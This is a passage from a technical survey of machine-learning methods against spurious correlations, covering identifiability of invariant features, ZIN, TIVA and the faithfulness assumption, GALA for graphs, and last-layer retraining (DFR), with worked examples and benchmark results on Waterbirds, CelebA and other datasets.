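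### A count for mixed features

Zhou and colleagues derive a number of environments that is enough in a linear model. The input has d dimensions, of which k are invariant, and the input may mix the features together, so an algorithm doesn't know which directions in the data are the invariant ones. The invariant part has the same distribution everywhere. In environment e, the spurious part is

Xₛ = μₑY + noise

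where μₑ is a list of d − k numbers that say how strongly each spurious dimension follows the label. The environments differ only in μₑ. To measure how well they cover the spurious dimensions, the paper forms the matrix

F = Σ (μₑ − μₑ′)(μₑ − μₑ′)ᵀ, summed over all pairs of environments

If F has full rank (d − k), the invariant part is identifiable, except in special cases where effects cancel exactly. A set of m environments has at most m − 1 independent differences, so full rank requires at least d − k + 1 environments.

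A case with one invariant and two spurious dimensions shows why d − k + 1 environments are needed, which here means three. Suppose the spurious dimensions follow the label with strengths (1, 1) in one environment and (2, 1) in another. The second spurious dimension has the same link to the label in both, so it looks as stable as the invariant one, as does any mixture of the two. A third environment with strengths (1, 2) would fix this because it changes the second dimension's link to the label. One with strengths (3, 1) would not help, because it changes only the first dimension's link again.

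For d = 20 and k = 4, the criterion requires 17 environments. An older condition by Arjovsky and colleagues, which Lin and colleagues reuse for linear mixtures, requires more than d − r + d/r environments, where r is the number of dimensions that Φ keeps. With r = 4, that means at least 22 environments, and few real datasets have that many.

Both conditions are sufficient, and neither is necessary. The synthetic experiments of Zhou and colleagues use d = 20, k = 4 and, by default, only four environments. The share of invariant features that the algorithm found still rose from 20% to 100% when the researchers increased the differences between environments. The features in these experiments were separate columns, which makes the problem much easier because the algorithm only has to choose among columns rather than all directions in the data.

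When the features come as separate columns, *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (Zhang, Shen and Zhang, 2026) proves identifiability in a linear model if each wrong set of features looks different in some pair of environments. Two environments can meet this condition for any number of features if all the relevant links change between them. So d − k + 1 reflects how much an algorithm must learn when it also has to unmix the features, as with photographs.

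### Diversity and computation

More environments do not help much if they are nearly alike. In their linear model, Zhou and colleagues show that the number of examples needed per environment is proportional to

k(d − k) / (m γ²)

where m is the number of environments and γ measures how much the spurious features differ between them. The result assumes that the differences cover all the spurious directions about equally well. Multiplying by m gives the total number of examples, which no longer depends on m. Doubling γ cuts the total to a quarter, whereas doubling the number of environments at the same γ leaves it unchanged.

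Their tests on standard benchmarks are less informative about this. On Waterbirds, IRM's worst-group accuracy rose from 74% in a low-diversity setting to 86% in a high-diversity one. But the high-diversity setting also removed the bias that the environments shared, and ERM improved too, from 68% to 84%. IRM's advantage over ERM shrank from 6 points to 2, and most of the improvement probably came from the weaker bias.

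Having enough information also doesn't guarantee that a practical algorithm can use it. Zhou and colleagues construct datasets, with as few as two environments, in which an exhaustive search can find the invariant direction from a manageable number of examples but no fast algorithm can. This worst-case result depends on an unproved assumption that a certain type of sparse search problem is hard. On their synthetic data, the best fast method needed up to 27 times as many examples as exhaustive search.

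Testing for invariance is also difficult. Patel applied several statistical tests to a truly invariant set, which they were meant to reject in 5% of runs. One standard test rejected it in every run with linear data, and another design rejected it in 49% of runs. Large differences between environments are partly responsible. They make a spurious link easier to see, but they also move each environment's data into a different region, where a test can reject invariance because the inputs changed, even if their relation to the label did not.

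Reward models are a current example where the relevant environments are usually unknown. Developers train a reward model to score a language model's answers, using pairs of answers in which a person preferred one. The model may learn to reward long or flattering answers if people happened to prefer those in the training data. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divides the network's representation into a part that determines the reward and a part that should contain no information about it. A second predictor is trained to recover the preference from the latter part, while the representation is adjusted to make this predictor fail.

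Yang and colleagues' reward model picked the better answer 85.6% of the time on mathematics problems from outside the training distribution, compared with 83.0% for a standard one. Its scores also varied less with answer length than those of two methods designed to remove length bias. But the training loss uses only the preference pairs, with no environment labels. If length helps to predict preference in those pairs, the loss doesn't identify it as spurious. The improvement must therefore come from an inductive bias, and Yang and colleagues describe the division of the representation as one.

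### Side variables in place of environment labels

ZIN, the method that Lin and colleagues propose, infers environments from a side variable Z. A function ρ reads Z and divides each example among K environments, in shares that add up to 1. In most of their experiments K is 2. ZIN then solves

min over Φ, w; max over ρ, w₁, …, w_K: R(w, Φ) + λ Σₖ [Rₖ(w, Φ) − Rₖ(wₖ, Φ)]

The parts of this objective do the following:

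- R(w, Φ) is the ordinary average loss. It favours features that predict the label.
- Rₖ(w, Φ) is the loss of the shared classifier w in inferred environment k, where each example counts in proportion to its share.
- Rₖ(wₖ, Φ) is the loss of a classifier fitted to environment k alone. It enters with a minus sign, so maximizing over wₖ makes this loss as small as possible.
- The difference in brackets is the improvement that a separate classifier brings. It is zero if the selected features have the same relation to the label in every inferred environment.
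- λ sets how much instability counts relative to accuracy.

Maximizing over ρ finds the division of the data that makes the selected features look least stable. Suppose the two-process example came with dates, and all the data from environment 1 were collected before any from environment 2. The best choice of ρ would then split the data between the two periods, and the penalties would be those in the table for IRM.

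Z has to meet two conditions. H(Y | A) denotes the loss of the best possible classifier for predicting Y from A. When the loss is logarithmic and each example is assigned to a single environment, this is the conditional entropy of Y given A.

- **Invariance preserving.** Once the invariant features are known, Z adds nothing about the label. In symbols, H(Y | Xᵥ, ρ(Z)) = H(Y | Xᵥ) for every function ρ.
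- **Non-invariance distinguishing.** The link between each spurious feature and the label varies with Z. In symbols, for every spurious feature Xₛᵏ there is a function ρ and a constant C > 0 such that H(Y | Xₛᵏ) − H(Y | Xₛᵏ, ρ(Z)) ≥ C.

Under these conditions and three further assumptions, Lin and colleagues prove that selecting all the invariant features and no others gives a lower objective than any other selection. Including a spurious feature adds a penalty of at least some fixed amount times λ, which outweighs any gain in accuracy if λ is large enough. A selection with only some of the invariant features has no penalty, but its loss is higher because it lacks useful information. λ also has an upper limit when the classifiers fit imperfectly, because it magnifies the errors in the estimated penalty.

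Two of the further assumptions are that every feature adds information about the label that the others lack, and that adding features to a spurious one never makes its penalty disappear. Both fail if the invariant features completely determine the label, as the species does on Waterbirds.

The theorem also assumes that each feature is a separate column that Φ either keeps or drops. Lin and colleagues extend it to linear mixtures, but they have no guarantee for general nonlinear feature extractors such as image networks. They note that this is also an open problem for IRM with known environments.

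### Why both conditions are necessary

The two conditions are necessary as well as sufficient for ZIN, and breaking each one causes a different error. For the network that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays, Z could be the ward to which the hospital later sent the patient. The ward is a consequence of the diagnosis, so it contains information about the label beyond what the lungs show. When ρ divides the patients by ward, pneumonia is more common in one group than in the other, even among patients whose lungs look the same. The relation between lung damage and the label then appears unstable, and ZIN may drop that feature.

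Now suppose that Z is the patient's day of birth. It gives no extra information about pneumonia, but the position of the metal token predicts the disease equally well for every day of birth, so no split of the data by Z can show that the token is unstable. Adding the token's position to the selected features lowers the loss without any penalty, so ZIN keeps it. A record of the hospital would be more useful, provided that it gives no information about the label beyond what the invariant features give.

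Lin and colleagues therefore advise using as many side variables as possible, as long as they meet the first condition. A variable is safe if every causal path between it and the label passes through the invariant features and is blocked once those features are known. A direct cause or direct effect of the label is never safe. Following this advice requires some knowledge of how the data were generated.

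An algorithm might try to do without Z and compute the environments from the inputs and labels themselves. Corollary 1 of the paper shows that this breaks the first condition if the division reveals the label. The simplest case is a division by the label, with all the ones in environment 1 and all the zeros in environment 2. A separate classifier can then always answer "one" in the first environment and "zero" in the second, with no loss at all. The penalty for any set of features is therefore its entire loss, and the objective becomes

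H(Y | Φ(X)) + λH(Y | Φ(X)) = (1 + λ)H(Y | Φ(X))

Minimizing this is the same as minimizing the ordinary loss, so ZIN reduces to ERM if its search can use the label to define environments. The corollary also covers divisions that give each example its own weight, as EIIL does. In practice, EIIL differs from ERM because it fixes the environments before it looks for stable features. Its results depend on the features learned by the ordinary model used to define those environments.

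### Tests of the conditions

Lin and colleagues tested both conditions on synthetic data spread over a square map. The invariant feature indicates the right label 80% of the time everywhere. The spurious feature does so 99.9% of the time in one half of the map and 80% in the other, and the halves differ only in the second coordinate. They measured accuracy in four test environments, in which the spurious feature was right between 10% and 99.9% of the time. Accuracies are in percent:

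| Input to ρ | Z adds nothing about Y | Spurious link varies with Z | Mean accuracy | Worst accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both coordinates | Yes | Yes | 78.8 | 77.3 |
| Second coordinate | Yes | Yes | 78.8 | 77.2 |
| First coordinate | Yes | No | 56.3 | 16.8 |
| Features X | No | Yes | 59.9 | 26.0 |
| Features X and label Y | No | Yes | 71.1 | 58.9 |

A classifier that uses only the invariant feature would reach about 80% accuracy, and ZIN comes close to this when Z meets both conditions. With the first coordinate as input, ZIN does no better than ERM, whose worst accuracy is 16.6%. With the features and labels as input, it does almost exactly as well as EIIL, which reaches 58.7%. The formula above suggests that this last version should become ERM. It does not, probably because the researchers used an approximation that learns ρ during a phase of ordinary training and then holds it fixed.

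In a similar experiment, the side variable was time, and the spurious feature became less reliable halfway through. When the feature's accuracy fell from 99.9% to 70%, ZIN reached a worst test accuracy of 75.4%, and IRM with the true environment labels reached 75.7%. When it fell only to 90%, the two methods reached 64.7% and 65.3%. The time index worked nearly as well as the true labels, but neither worked well when the environments were too similar.

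Environments chosen by hand can be worse than inferred ones. To predict house prices, the researchers trained models on houses built between 1900 and 1950 and tested them on houses built later, with the year of construction as Z. In the worst test period, the mean squared error was 0.48 for ZIN, 0.67 for ERM, and 0.68 for IRM, which was given five environments of ten years each. The researchers had also adjusted the prices to make them comparable between years, which makes the year less informative about the label and helps to satisfy the first condition.

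The test on CelebA, a collection of photographs of celebrities, is closer to the problems that last-layer retraining addresses. The task is to recognize whether a person is smiling. In the training data most of the women smile and most of the men do not, so gender is a spurious feature. ZIN received no gender labels, only human annotations of up to seven other attributes, such as youth, blond hair and eyeglasses. Accuracies are again in percent:

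| Method | Extra information | Mean test accuracy | Worst test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 70.8 | 47.6 |
| EIIL | None | 71.5 | 50.5 |
| ZIN | One attribute | 70.8 | 47.6 |
| ZIN | Four attributes | 75.2 | 63.5 |
| ZIN | Seven attributes | 76.3 | 67.3 |
| IRM | Environments based on gender | 78.4 | 75.0 |

One attribute brought no improvement, presumably because it hardly separates photographs in which gender and smiling go together from the others. Seven attributes closed about 70% of the worst-case gap between ERM and IRM. However, one of the seven is high cheekbones, and smiling may raise the cheeks enough to influence that annotation. If so, the attribute is an effect of the label, and Lin and colleagues advise against using such attributes. The improvement therefore shows that side variables can help in practice, but not that these seven satisfy the theorem's conditions.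 The researchers kept a pretrained feature extractor fixed because IRM tends to overfit when it trains a large network.

In the last test, the task was to identify the type of land cover from satellite measurements. The researchers trained on places outside Africa and tested on Africa:

| Method | Side variable | Accuracy outside Africa | Accuracy in Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 75.9 | 58.3 |
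| EIIL | None | 72.6 | 64.8 |
| ZIN | Climate | 72.6 | 62.5 |
| ZIN | Latitude and longitude | 72.2 | 66.1 |

Lin and colleagues attribute the difference between the two side variables to the first condition: climate helps to predict land cover directly, so it adds information about the label. This is plausible but can't be the whole explanation. The climate variables in this test are averages over time, which depend mostly on where a place is, so any division by climate can be approximated by a division by latitude and longitude. If climate breaks the condition, location must break it too, because the condition has to hold for every function of Z. Location may have done better because the small network that computes ρ found a division that relied less on climate.

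EIIL used no side variable and still did better than ZIN did with climate as its side variable. Lin and colleagues suspect that EIIL's first model happened to learn the spurious features here, as the method assumes it will.

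## Can an assumption replace extra information?

The methods in the previous section all added either environment labels or a side variable to the pooled pairs. The theorem of Lin and colleagues applies only to learners that make no further assumptions, so an assumption that excludes the rival process could make the invariant features identifiable without new data. *Provably Invariant Learning without Domain Information* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) tries this approach.

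Their method, TIVA, assumes that the input contains a third kind of variable, X_z, which by itself says nothing about the label. In a photograph of a cat on a sofa, the pattern of the curtains might be one. TIVA uses the same objective as ZIN, but the function that divides the data into environments reads part of the input instead of a side variable:

ρ(X) = v(u(X)), subject to I(u(X), Y) = 0

Here u extracts features u(X) from the input, v maps them to environments, and I is mutual information, which is zero exactly when u(X) and Y are independent. One version of TIVA selects u(X) from the columns of a table. The other trains one network to compute u(X) and a second to predict the label from u(X).

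Testing whether a variable is independent of the label is relatively easy. But ZIN's first condition is that the variable adds no information about the label once the invariant features are known, and nobody can test that directly without knowing those features. TIVA relies on faithfulness to infer this condition from the variable's independence from the label.

### Faithfulness and the lemma

A causal graph has an arrow from each variable to each of its direct effects. The descendants of a variable are all its effects, direct and indirect. Two properties link the graph to the data:

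- **Markov property.** If the graph separates two variables, they are independent in the data. In particular, given its direct causes, a variable is independent of everything that is not its descendant.
- **Faithfulness.** If two variables are independent in the data, the graph separates them. Independence never results from influences that happen to cancel out.

The Markov property holds in any structural causal model with independent disturbances. Faithfulness is an additional assumption. With both, Lemma 1 of the paper takes three steps:

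1. Suppose that u(X) is independent of Y.
2. A chain of arrows connects Y to each of its descendants, so under faithfulness every descendant depends on Y. Therefore u(X) is not a descendant of Y.
3. By the Markov property, Y is independent of u(X) given the direct causes of Y, which are the invariant features.

The conclusion is ZIN's first condition. TIVA's main theorem still requires the second condition, which is that the link between each spurious feature and the label varies with some variable independent of the label.

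### An example with four variables

Suppose that X_v causes Y, and that Y and X_z both cause X_s. All noise is normally distributed and independent:

- X_v = noise with variance 1
- Y = X_v + noise with variance 1
- X_z = noise with variance 1
- X_s = Y + X_z + noise with variance 2

X_z is independent of Y, so TIVA can use it to form environments. Among examples with X_s = 2, the average of Y is 1.5 where X_z is −1 and 0.5 where X_z is 1. Among examples with X_v = 2, the average of Y is 2 for every value of X_z. Dividing the data by X_z therefore shows that X_s is unstable, without making X_v look unstable.

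The role swap from the impossibility proof still produces a rival, in which X_s and X_z cause Y and X_v is an effect:

- X_z = noise with variance 1
- X_s = X_z + noise with variance 4
- Y = 0.5X_s − 0.5X_z + noise with variance 1
- X_v = 0.5Y + noise with variance 0.5

This model gives the four variables the same joint distribution. But X_z now affects Y in two ways. Raising X_z by 1 raises X_s by 1, which raises Y by 0.5, and it also lowers Y directly by 0.5. The two effects have to cancel exactly because X_z and Y are independent in the data, and this exact cancellation violates faithfulness.

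Any other model in which X_s causes Y has the same problem. X_z and X_s are correlated, so some path in the graph connects them, and the arrow from X_s to Y extends that path to Y. X_z and Y can then be independent only if another path cancels the effect of this one.

Even with faithfulness, however, TIVA can keep a spurious feature. Suppose that Y comes first, with variance 2, that X_v equals 0.5Y plus noise of variance 0.5, and that X_z and X_s keep their original equations. The data are again the same, and nothing cancels, so faithfulness holds. X_v is now an effect of the label, which makes it spurious under the causal definition. TIVA would still keep it, because its link to the label doesn't vary with X_z. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that independences alone cannot determine the direction of the arrow between X_v and Y. Their theorem excludes this model only by requiring that every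 spurious feature have an unstable link to the label.

The theorem also requires that the classifier not use X_z, a restriction the paper does not state. In the example, X_s − X_z equals Y plus noise for every value of X_z. A classifier that uses both variables can therefore exploit the spurious feature without penalty, and if it also uses X_v, its loss is lower than with X_v alone. Tan and colleagues let the classifier select any column and keep the ZIN paper's assumption that adding features never makes a spurious feature's penalty disappear. That assumption could hold when the side variable was outside the input, but with X_z among the features it contradicts the theorem's other requirement. Reserving X_z for the environment function would repair the theorem.

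### The two-process example again

The two-process example has no X_z. Both of its features predict the label, so the version of TIVA that selects columns has no suitable column to select.

The version that learns u could still find a function that is independent of the label, namely whether X₁ and X₂ agree. For each label, they agree in 67.5% of the examples. But this function breaks ZIN's first condition, because dividing the examples by agreement makes the invariant feature X₁ look unstable. In the first process, X₁ predicts the label correctly 94% of the time when the features agree and only 35% of the time when they disagree.

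Lemma 1 does not cover this case. Agreement depends on X₂, an effect of the label in the first process, and is independent of the label only because the probabilities are the same for both labels. If u can be any function of the input, faithfulness has to rule out accidental independence for every function a network might learn, which is a much stronger assumption than ruling it out for a few named variables.

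### How well TIVA works

Tan and colleagues reused the datasets from the ZIN paper. In the synthetic rows below, the invariant feature is right 80% of the time, and the percentages in the first column are the spurious feature's accuracy in the two halves of the training period. The other figures are accuracies in percent, for the worst test environment or, in the land-cover test, for Africa:

| Test | Side variable in TIVA's input | ERM | ZIN | TIVA, selected u | TIVA, learned u |
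|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, 99.9% and 70% | Time index | 25.8 | 75.4 | 74.6 | 58.2 |
| Synthetic, 99.9% and 90% | Time index | 7.6 | 64.7 | 34.8 | 34.3 |
| Land cover | Latitude and longitude | 58.3 | 66.1 | 68.3 | 68.3 |
| Smiling (CelebA) | None | 47.6 | 67.3 | 45.7 | 60.3 |

In the first three rows, ZIN received the time or location separately, while TIVA received it as part of the input and had to find it. TIVA matched or beat ZIN in two of these rows but did much worse in the other. When the researchers replaced the time index in the first row with random numbers, which are also independent of the label, TIVA's accuracy fell to 26.6%, about the same as ERM's. The variable must therefore reveal changes in the spurious link as well as be independent of the label.

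CelebA best tests the method's central claim, because TIVA received only the photographs. Selecting from the outputs of a pretrained network did not help, but learning u raised the worst accuracy by almost 13 points over ERM. Images in which smiling and gender agreed made up 65% of one inferred environment and 37% of the other, so the division exposed the spurious link. This shows that photographs can contain usable information about environments, but not that the learned u satisfies the lemma.

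### Restrictions on the form of the equations

Faithfulness cannot give the direction of an arrow between two variables that have no third variable to help. *Application of Causal Inference to Genomic Analysis* describes an alternative, the additive noise model, which restricts the equation to

Y = f(X) + N, with N independent of X

Spirtes and Zhang (2016) explain in *Causal discovery and inference* that the causal direction can be identified when the noise is independent of the cause and the equation has a suitably restricted form. If the equation is linear, the direction is identifiable unless both the cause and the noise are normally distributed.

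For example, let X and N be independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and let Y = X + N. In the forward direction, the noise has the same spread for every X. In the backward direction, the best prediction of X is Y/2. Its error ranges from −0.5 to 0.5 at Y = 1, but only from −0.05 to 0.05 at Y = 0.1, because X must then lie between 0 and 0.1. The error depends on Y, so no additive noise model fits in the backward direction.

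Pooling data from different environments can break this assumption even if it holds in each one. In the three-equation example of Arjovsky and colleagues, X₁ and the noise in Y each have variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. With equal shares of data, a large value of X₁ suggests that an example comes from the second environment, where the noise is also larger. The variance of Y around X₁ is about 14 where X₁ is 0 and about 19 where X₁ is 10. With enough data, a test for independent noise would therefore reject the correct direction.

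The restriction does not resolve the two-process example either. For binary variables, noise means flipping the value with a fixed probability. Every variable in the example is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so a model that flips values a quarter of the time fits in both directions, with X₁ as a noisy copy of Y or Y as a noisy copy of X₁.

Dropping the restriction requires data from more environments. Montagna (2025), in *On the Identifiability of Causal Graphs with the Invariance Principle*, allows arbitrary invertible equations with normal noise, and recovers the whole causal graph from a base dataset and two further environments with different noise variances. *Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2026) also needs two further environments for invertible models, and notes that working from purely observational data requires assuming additive noise or a variant of it. Both papers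 still assume a form of faithfulness, as well as smooth, invertible equations. A class label with a few possible values does not have such an equation.

### Minimal assumptions for graph data

Chen and colleagues, who proved a version of the impossibility theorem for graphs such as molecules, propose two assumptions that they call minimal:

- **Variation sufficiency.** For every spurious piece of the graph, the link to the label differs between at least two environments, while the invariant piece keeps its link.
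- **Variation consistency.** The same piece has the stronger link to the label in every environment.

The second assumption excludes, for example, a case where the invariant piece differs from the label 20% of the time in both environments, while the spurious piece differs from it 10% of the time in one and 30% in the other. After pooling, both pieces differ from the label 20% of the time, so swapping them leaves the pooled distribution unchanged.

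Both processes in the two-process example satisfy variation sufficiency and variation consistency, so these assumptions are not enough for any algorithm to identify the invariant feature.

GALA, the method Chen and colleagues propose, adds a condition on how the data are divided. It trains an ordinary network, separates the graphs the network classifies correctly from the rest, and looks for the piece that graphs with the same label share across the two sets. In the two-process example, an ordinary network relies on X₂, so X₂ is always right in the first set and always wrong in the second, while X₁ is right 75% of the time in both. This division therefore favours X₁, which is the correct choice for the first process but the wrong one for the second.

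GALA nevertheless outperformed ERM in both situations in experiments on synthetic graphs. Accuracy rose from 42.7% to 72.5% when the spurious piece had the stronger link, and from 77.3% to 84.3% when the invariant piece did.

The validation data may explain part of this. GALA received no environment labels, but Chen and colleagues chose its settings using data from a different distribution than the training data. In the synthetic graphs used for validation, the spurious link was 20 percentage points weaker than in training. In the validation set for coloured digits converted to graphs, the link between colour and label was reversed, as it was in the test set.

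### Can anyone check the assumptions?

The usual argument for faithfulness is that exact cancellation would be a coincidence. In the four-variable rival, the direct effect of X_z must be exactly −0.5. If that effect were drawn at random from a continuous range, it would have zero probability of equaling −0.5.

But with finite data, a near-cancellation can look like independence. If the direct effect were −0.49, the correlation between X_z and Y would be about 0.007, and a standard test at the 5% level would miss it more often than not with fewer than roughly 77,000 examples. *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference* (2012) studies the stronger assumption that no dependence is close to zero unless it is exactly zero. It finds that models near a cancellation can make up a large share of all possible models. The assumption is restrictive even for simple tree-shaped graphs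 if they have many variables. *Nonlinearity, Feedback and Uniform Consistency in Causal Structural Learning* (2023) examines a weaker substitute.

Exact cancellation can also arise by design. A good thermostat makes indoor temperature nearly independent of outdoor temperature, although one affects the other. Cancellation also occurs in TIVA's synthetic data, where time changes how reliably the spurious feature follows the label. The two labels are equally common and the errors are symmetric, so the feature has the same distribution at all times. This makes time and the spurious feature independent even though the causal graph has an arrow between them, which violates faithfulness. The violation is harmless there because Lemma 1 only needs every effect of the label to depend on the label.

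The requirement that every spurious feature have an unstable link is even harder to check, because you have to know which features are spurious. Tan and colleagues checked it on synthetic data, where they did know. They report that the time index reduces uncertainty about the label by 0.57 to 1.31. But a binary label has at most 1 bit of uncertainty, or 0.69 with natural logarithms, so the larger figures cannot be the reduction in uncertainty used in the theorem. They probably include the extra loss of a classifier tested on shifted data.

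TIVA's theorem requires the spurious features to vary with X_z, so Tan and colleagues are wrong to say that the method imposes no inductive bias on those features. They also say that it needs no additional information. That is correct if "additional" means outside the input, but what counts as input depends on how someone arranged the data table. In the land-cover test, latitude and longitude were auxiliary information for ZIN and ordinary input for TIVA.

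"No auxiliary data" would be a fairer description of TIVA than "no auxiliary information", because its assumptions are information in the everyday sense. Like a side variable, they rule out processes that the pooled data cannot. People can check a side variable, such as a hospital record, by inspecting it or collecting it again, but a violated assumption may leave no trace in the training data. Someone who knows enough to defend the assumptions for a particular column, such as a timestamp, could also give that column to ZIN. TIVA is most useful when nobody can name such a column, but its assumptions are also hardest to defend then.

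## How does last-layer retraining work, and what did it show?

IRM, ZIN and TIVA try to build a classifier on stable features alone. Deep feature reweighting (DFR), proposed by Kirichenko and colleagues, instead keeps all the features the network has learned and retrains only the last layer, using a small reweighting set in which all groups are equally represented. Building that set requires labels for the spurious attribute, so DFR uses auxiliary information and the impossibility theorem doesn't apply to it.

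### The procedure

DFR has five steps:

1. Train the whole network with ERM on the full training set. This step uses no group labels.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze the rest. Run the held-out images through the network and store their features, which for a ResNet-50 are 2,048 numbers per image. Rescale each feature to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
3. Draw a balanced subset of the held-out data, with all of the smallest group and equally many random examples from each of the others.
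4. Fit a new last layer to this subset by logistic regression with an L1 penalty.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times and average the weights.

For two classes, step 4 solves

minimize over w and b: Σⱼ log(1 + exp(−yⱼ(w·zⱼ + b))) + λ Σₖ |wₖ|

where zⱼ contains the features of example j, yⱼ is its label (+1 or −1), and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the main version of DFR, λ is the only setting to tune. Kirichenko and colleagues fitted the last layer on one half of the validation set, chose the λ with the best worst-group accuracy on the other half, and then refitted on the whole set.

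The L1 penalty matters because the reweighting set is small. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) lists 133 waterbirds on each background in the Waterbirds validation set, so a balanced subset has only 532 images for fitting 2,048 weights. Many classifiers can fit so few images perfectly, including some that still use the background. The penalty pushes the weights of unhelpful features to exactly zero. Kirichenko and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 92.9% to 87.7% without the penalty.

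Averaging helps because each balanced subset leaves out most of the larger groups. On CelebA, a single fit reached a worst-group accuracy of 85%, and the average of three fits reached 88.6%.

An invented example shows how new weights alone can repair a classifier. Suppose the two labels are equally common and the network extracts two features, one for the bird and one for the background, each equal to +1 or −1. The bird feature matches the label in 90% of images and the background feature in 95% of training images, and their errors are independent. Logistic regression gives each feature a weight equal to its log-odds of matching the label, which is ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.2 for the bird and ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.9 for the background. Because the background has the larger weight, the classifier follows it whenever the two features disagree. The classifier is therefore right on 95% of images like the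 training data but wrong on every image with a misleading background.

In a balanced set, the background matches the label half the time, so its weight becomes ln(0.5/0.5) = 0. The refitted classifier predicts from the bird alone and is right 90% of the time in every group. With the same features, worst-group accuracy rises from 0% to 90%, while average accuracy falls by five percentage points.

### Does the network learn the core features?

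The repair is possible only if the network represents the bird well, even when the background predicts the label almost perfectly. To test this, Kirichenko and colleagues made versions of Waterbirds in which the background matches the label in 50%, 95% or 100% of the training images, and one version with the birds on plain grey. They trained a ResNet-50 on each and measured its worst-group accuracy, in percent, on normal images and on grey ones:

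| Training images | Test on normal images | Test on grey background |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches in 50% | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4 | 94.0 |
| Grey background only | 75.2 | 95.5 |

The network in the third row never saw a bird on the wrong background during training, and it performs very badly on normal images. With the background removed, it reaches 94%, almost as high as a network trained only on grey images. The researchers found that the network's score for a normal image is close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. A misleading background can therefore cause a wrong classification even when the network has recognized the bird.

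The reversed task, with the background as the label, gave similar results. With a 100% correlation between bird and background, worst-group accuracy was 36.1% on normal images and 92.7% on images without the bird. The network's reliance on backgrounds in the original task is therefore not just a general bias toward backgrounds.

All of these networks had first been trained on ImageNet, which has 1.2 million labelled photographs, and many of the features they used to recognize birds probably came from that training. With ImageNet features and no training on Waterbirds, refitting the last layer gave a worst-group accuracy of 88.7%. When the network was instead trained on Waterbirds from random weights, DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 6.9% to only 53.9%. The Waterbirds training set, with fewer than 5,000 images, is probably too small to train a network to recognize birds. CelebA, which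 is much larger, gives better evidence that ERM itself learns core features, because DFR reached 85.0% there with a network trained from random weights and only 73.1% with unmodified ImageNet features.

The Dominoes experiments also used networks without pretraining. The top half of each image shows a handwritten 0 or 1, which is easy to recognize and is the spurious feature. The bottom half determines the label and shows either a 7 or a 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck. When the two halves matched in every training image, the networks relied on the top half alone and scored 0% on the worst group.

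Kirichenko and colleagues tested whether these networks' features contain information about the bottom half by fitting a new linear classifier to the frozen features, using group-balanced data. If this classifier predicts the label accurately in every group, the features contain that information. Blacking out the top half would be an imperfect test, because an empty image looks more like a 1 than a 0. For digits and clothing, the new classifier worked well even at 100% correlation. At 95% and 99%, it worked for all three pairs, with accuracy close to that of a network trained without the top half.

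Decoding failed for cars and trucks at 100% correlation. The researchers attribute this to photographs of vehicles being much more complex than handwritten digits. If a network can already predict every label from the digit, learning vehicle features does little to reduce its training loss.

A control experiment weakens the result for clothing too. The researchers trained networks on only the top halves of the images, then fitted a linear classifier to their features on complete images. Accuracy was 92.5% for digits, 92.1% for clothing and 61.4% for vehicles. For clothing and vehicles, this is about as good as decoding from the networks trained on complete images at 100% correlation, so general-purpose features learned from zeros and ones are enough to explain the clothing result. At 100% correlation, there is clear evidence of additional learning only for digits, where decoded accuracy was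 99%. The evidence is much stronger at 95% and 99% correlation, where decoding beat the control on all three pairs.

### Results on the benchmarks

Kirichenko and colleagues tested DFR on four standard datasets. Apart from Waterbirds, these were:

- CelebA, where the task is to recognize blond hair. Gender is the spurious attribute, and blond men make up 1% of the training data.
- MultiNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it, or neither. Words such as "never" are more common in contradictions.
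- CivilComments, where the task is to recognize toxic comments. The spurious attribute is whether a comment mentions a group such as women or Muslims.

They compared DFR with ERM and five methods designed to improve performance on the worst group. JTT trains a second network with extra weight on the examples the first one got wrong. CnC finds difficult examples in a similar way and trains the network to give examples of the same class similar features. SUBG trains the whole network on a balanced subset, and Group DRO gives more weight to groups with a high loss. SSA uses the group labels in the validation set to predict those in the training set.

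The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. "Tuning" means that a method used group labels only to choose its settings, and "fitting" that it also trained on the labelled validation examples:

| Method | Group labels, training set | Group labels, validation set | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | No | 74.9 | 46.9 | 65.9 | 55.6 |
| JTT | No | Tuning | 86.7 | 81.1 | 72.6 | 69.3 |
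| CnC | No | Tuning | 88.5 | 88.8 | – | 68.9 |
| SUBG | Yes | Tuning | 89.1 | 85.6 | 68.9 | – |
| Group DRO | Yes | Tuning | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |
| SSA | No | Fitting and tuning | 89.0 | 89.8 | 76.6 | 69.9 |
| DFR | No | Fitting and tuning | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 | 70.1 |

DFR improved worst-group accuracy over ERM by 9 to 41 points and was about as good as Group DRO, which needs group labels for the entire training set. Average accuracy fell by about four points on Waterbirds and CelebA, by five on CivilComments, and by less than one on MultiNLI.

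SSA is the fairest comparison for DFR because it used the same labels in the same way. Each method outperformed the other on two datasets. The comparison with Group DRO on Waterbirds is less even because DFR could fit its last layer to 133 waterbirds on land from the validation set, while the training set has only 56.

The reweighting set should also consist of images that the network has not trained on. Kirichenko and colleagues tried two versions of DFR that drew the balanced subset from the training set instead. In one of them, they removed the minority groups before training the feature extractor:

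| Data for the features | Data for the last layer | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training set | Validation set | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 | 70.1 |
| Training set | Training set | 90.2 | 80.7 | 71.5 | 58.0 |
| Training set without minority groups | Training set | 89.9 | 89.0 | 73.0 | 66.5 |

Removing the minority groups from the first stage improved the result on three of the four datasets. This is probably because a network fits its few minority examples so closely that their features no longer resemble those of new examples from the same groups, so a last layer fitted to those features works poorly on new data. If the network was not trained on the minority examples, their features are representative of new examples from those groups.

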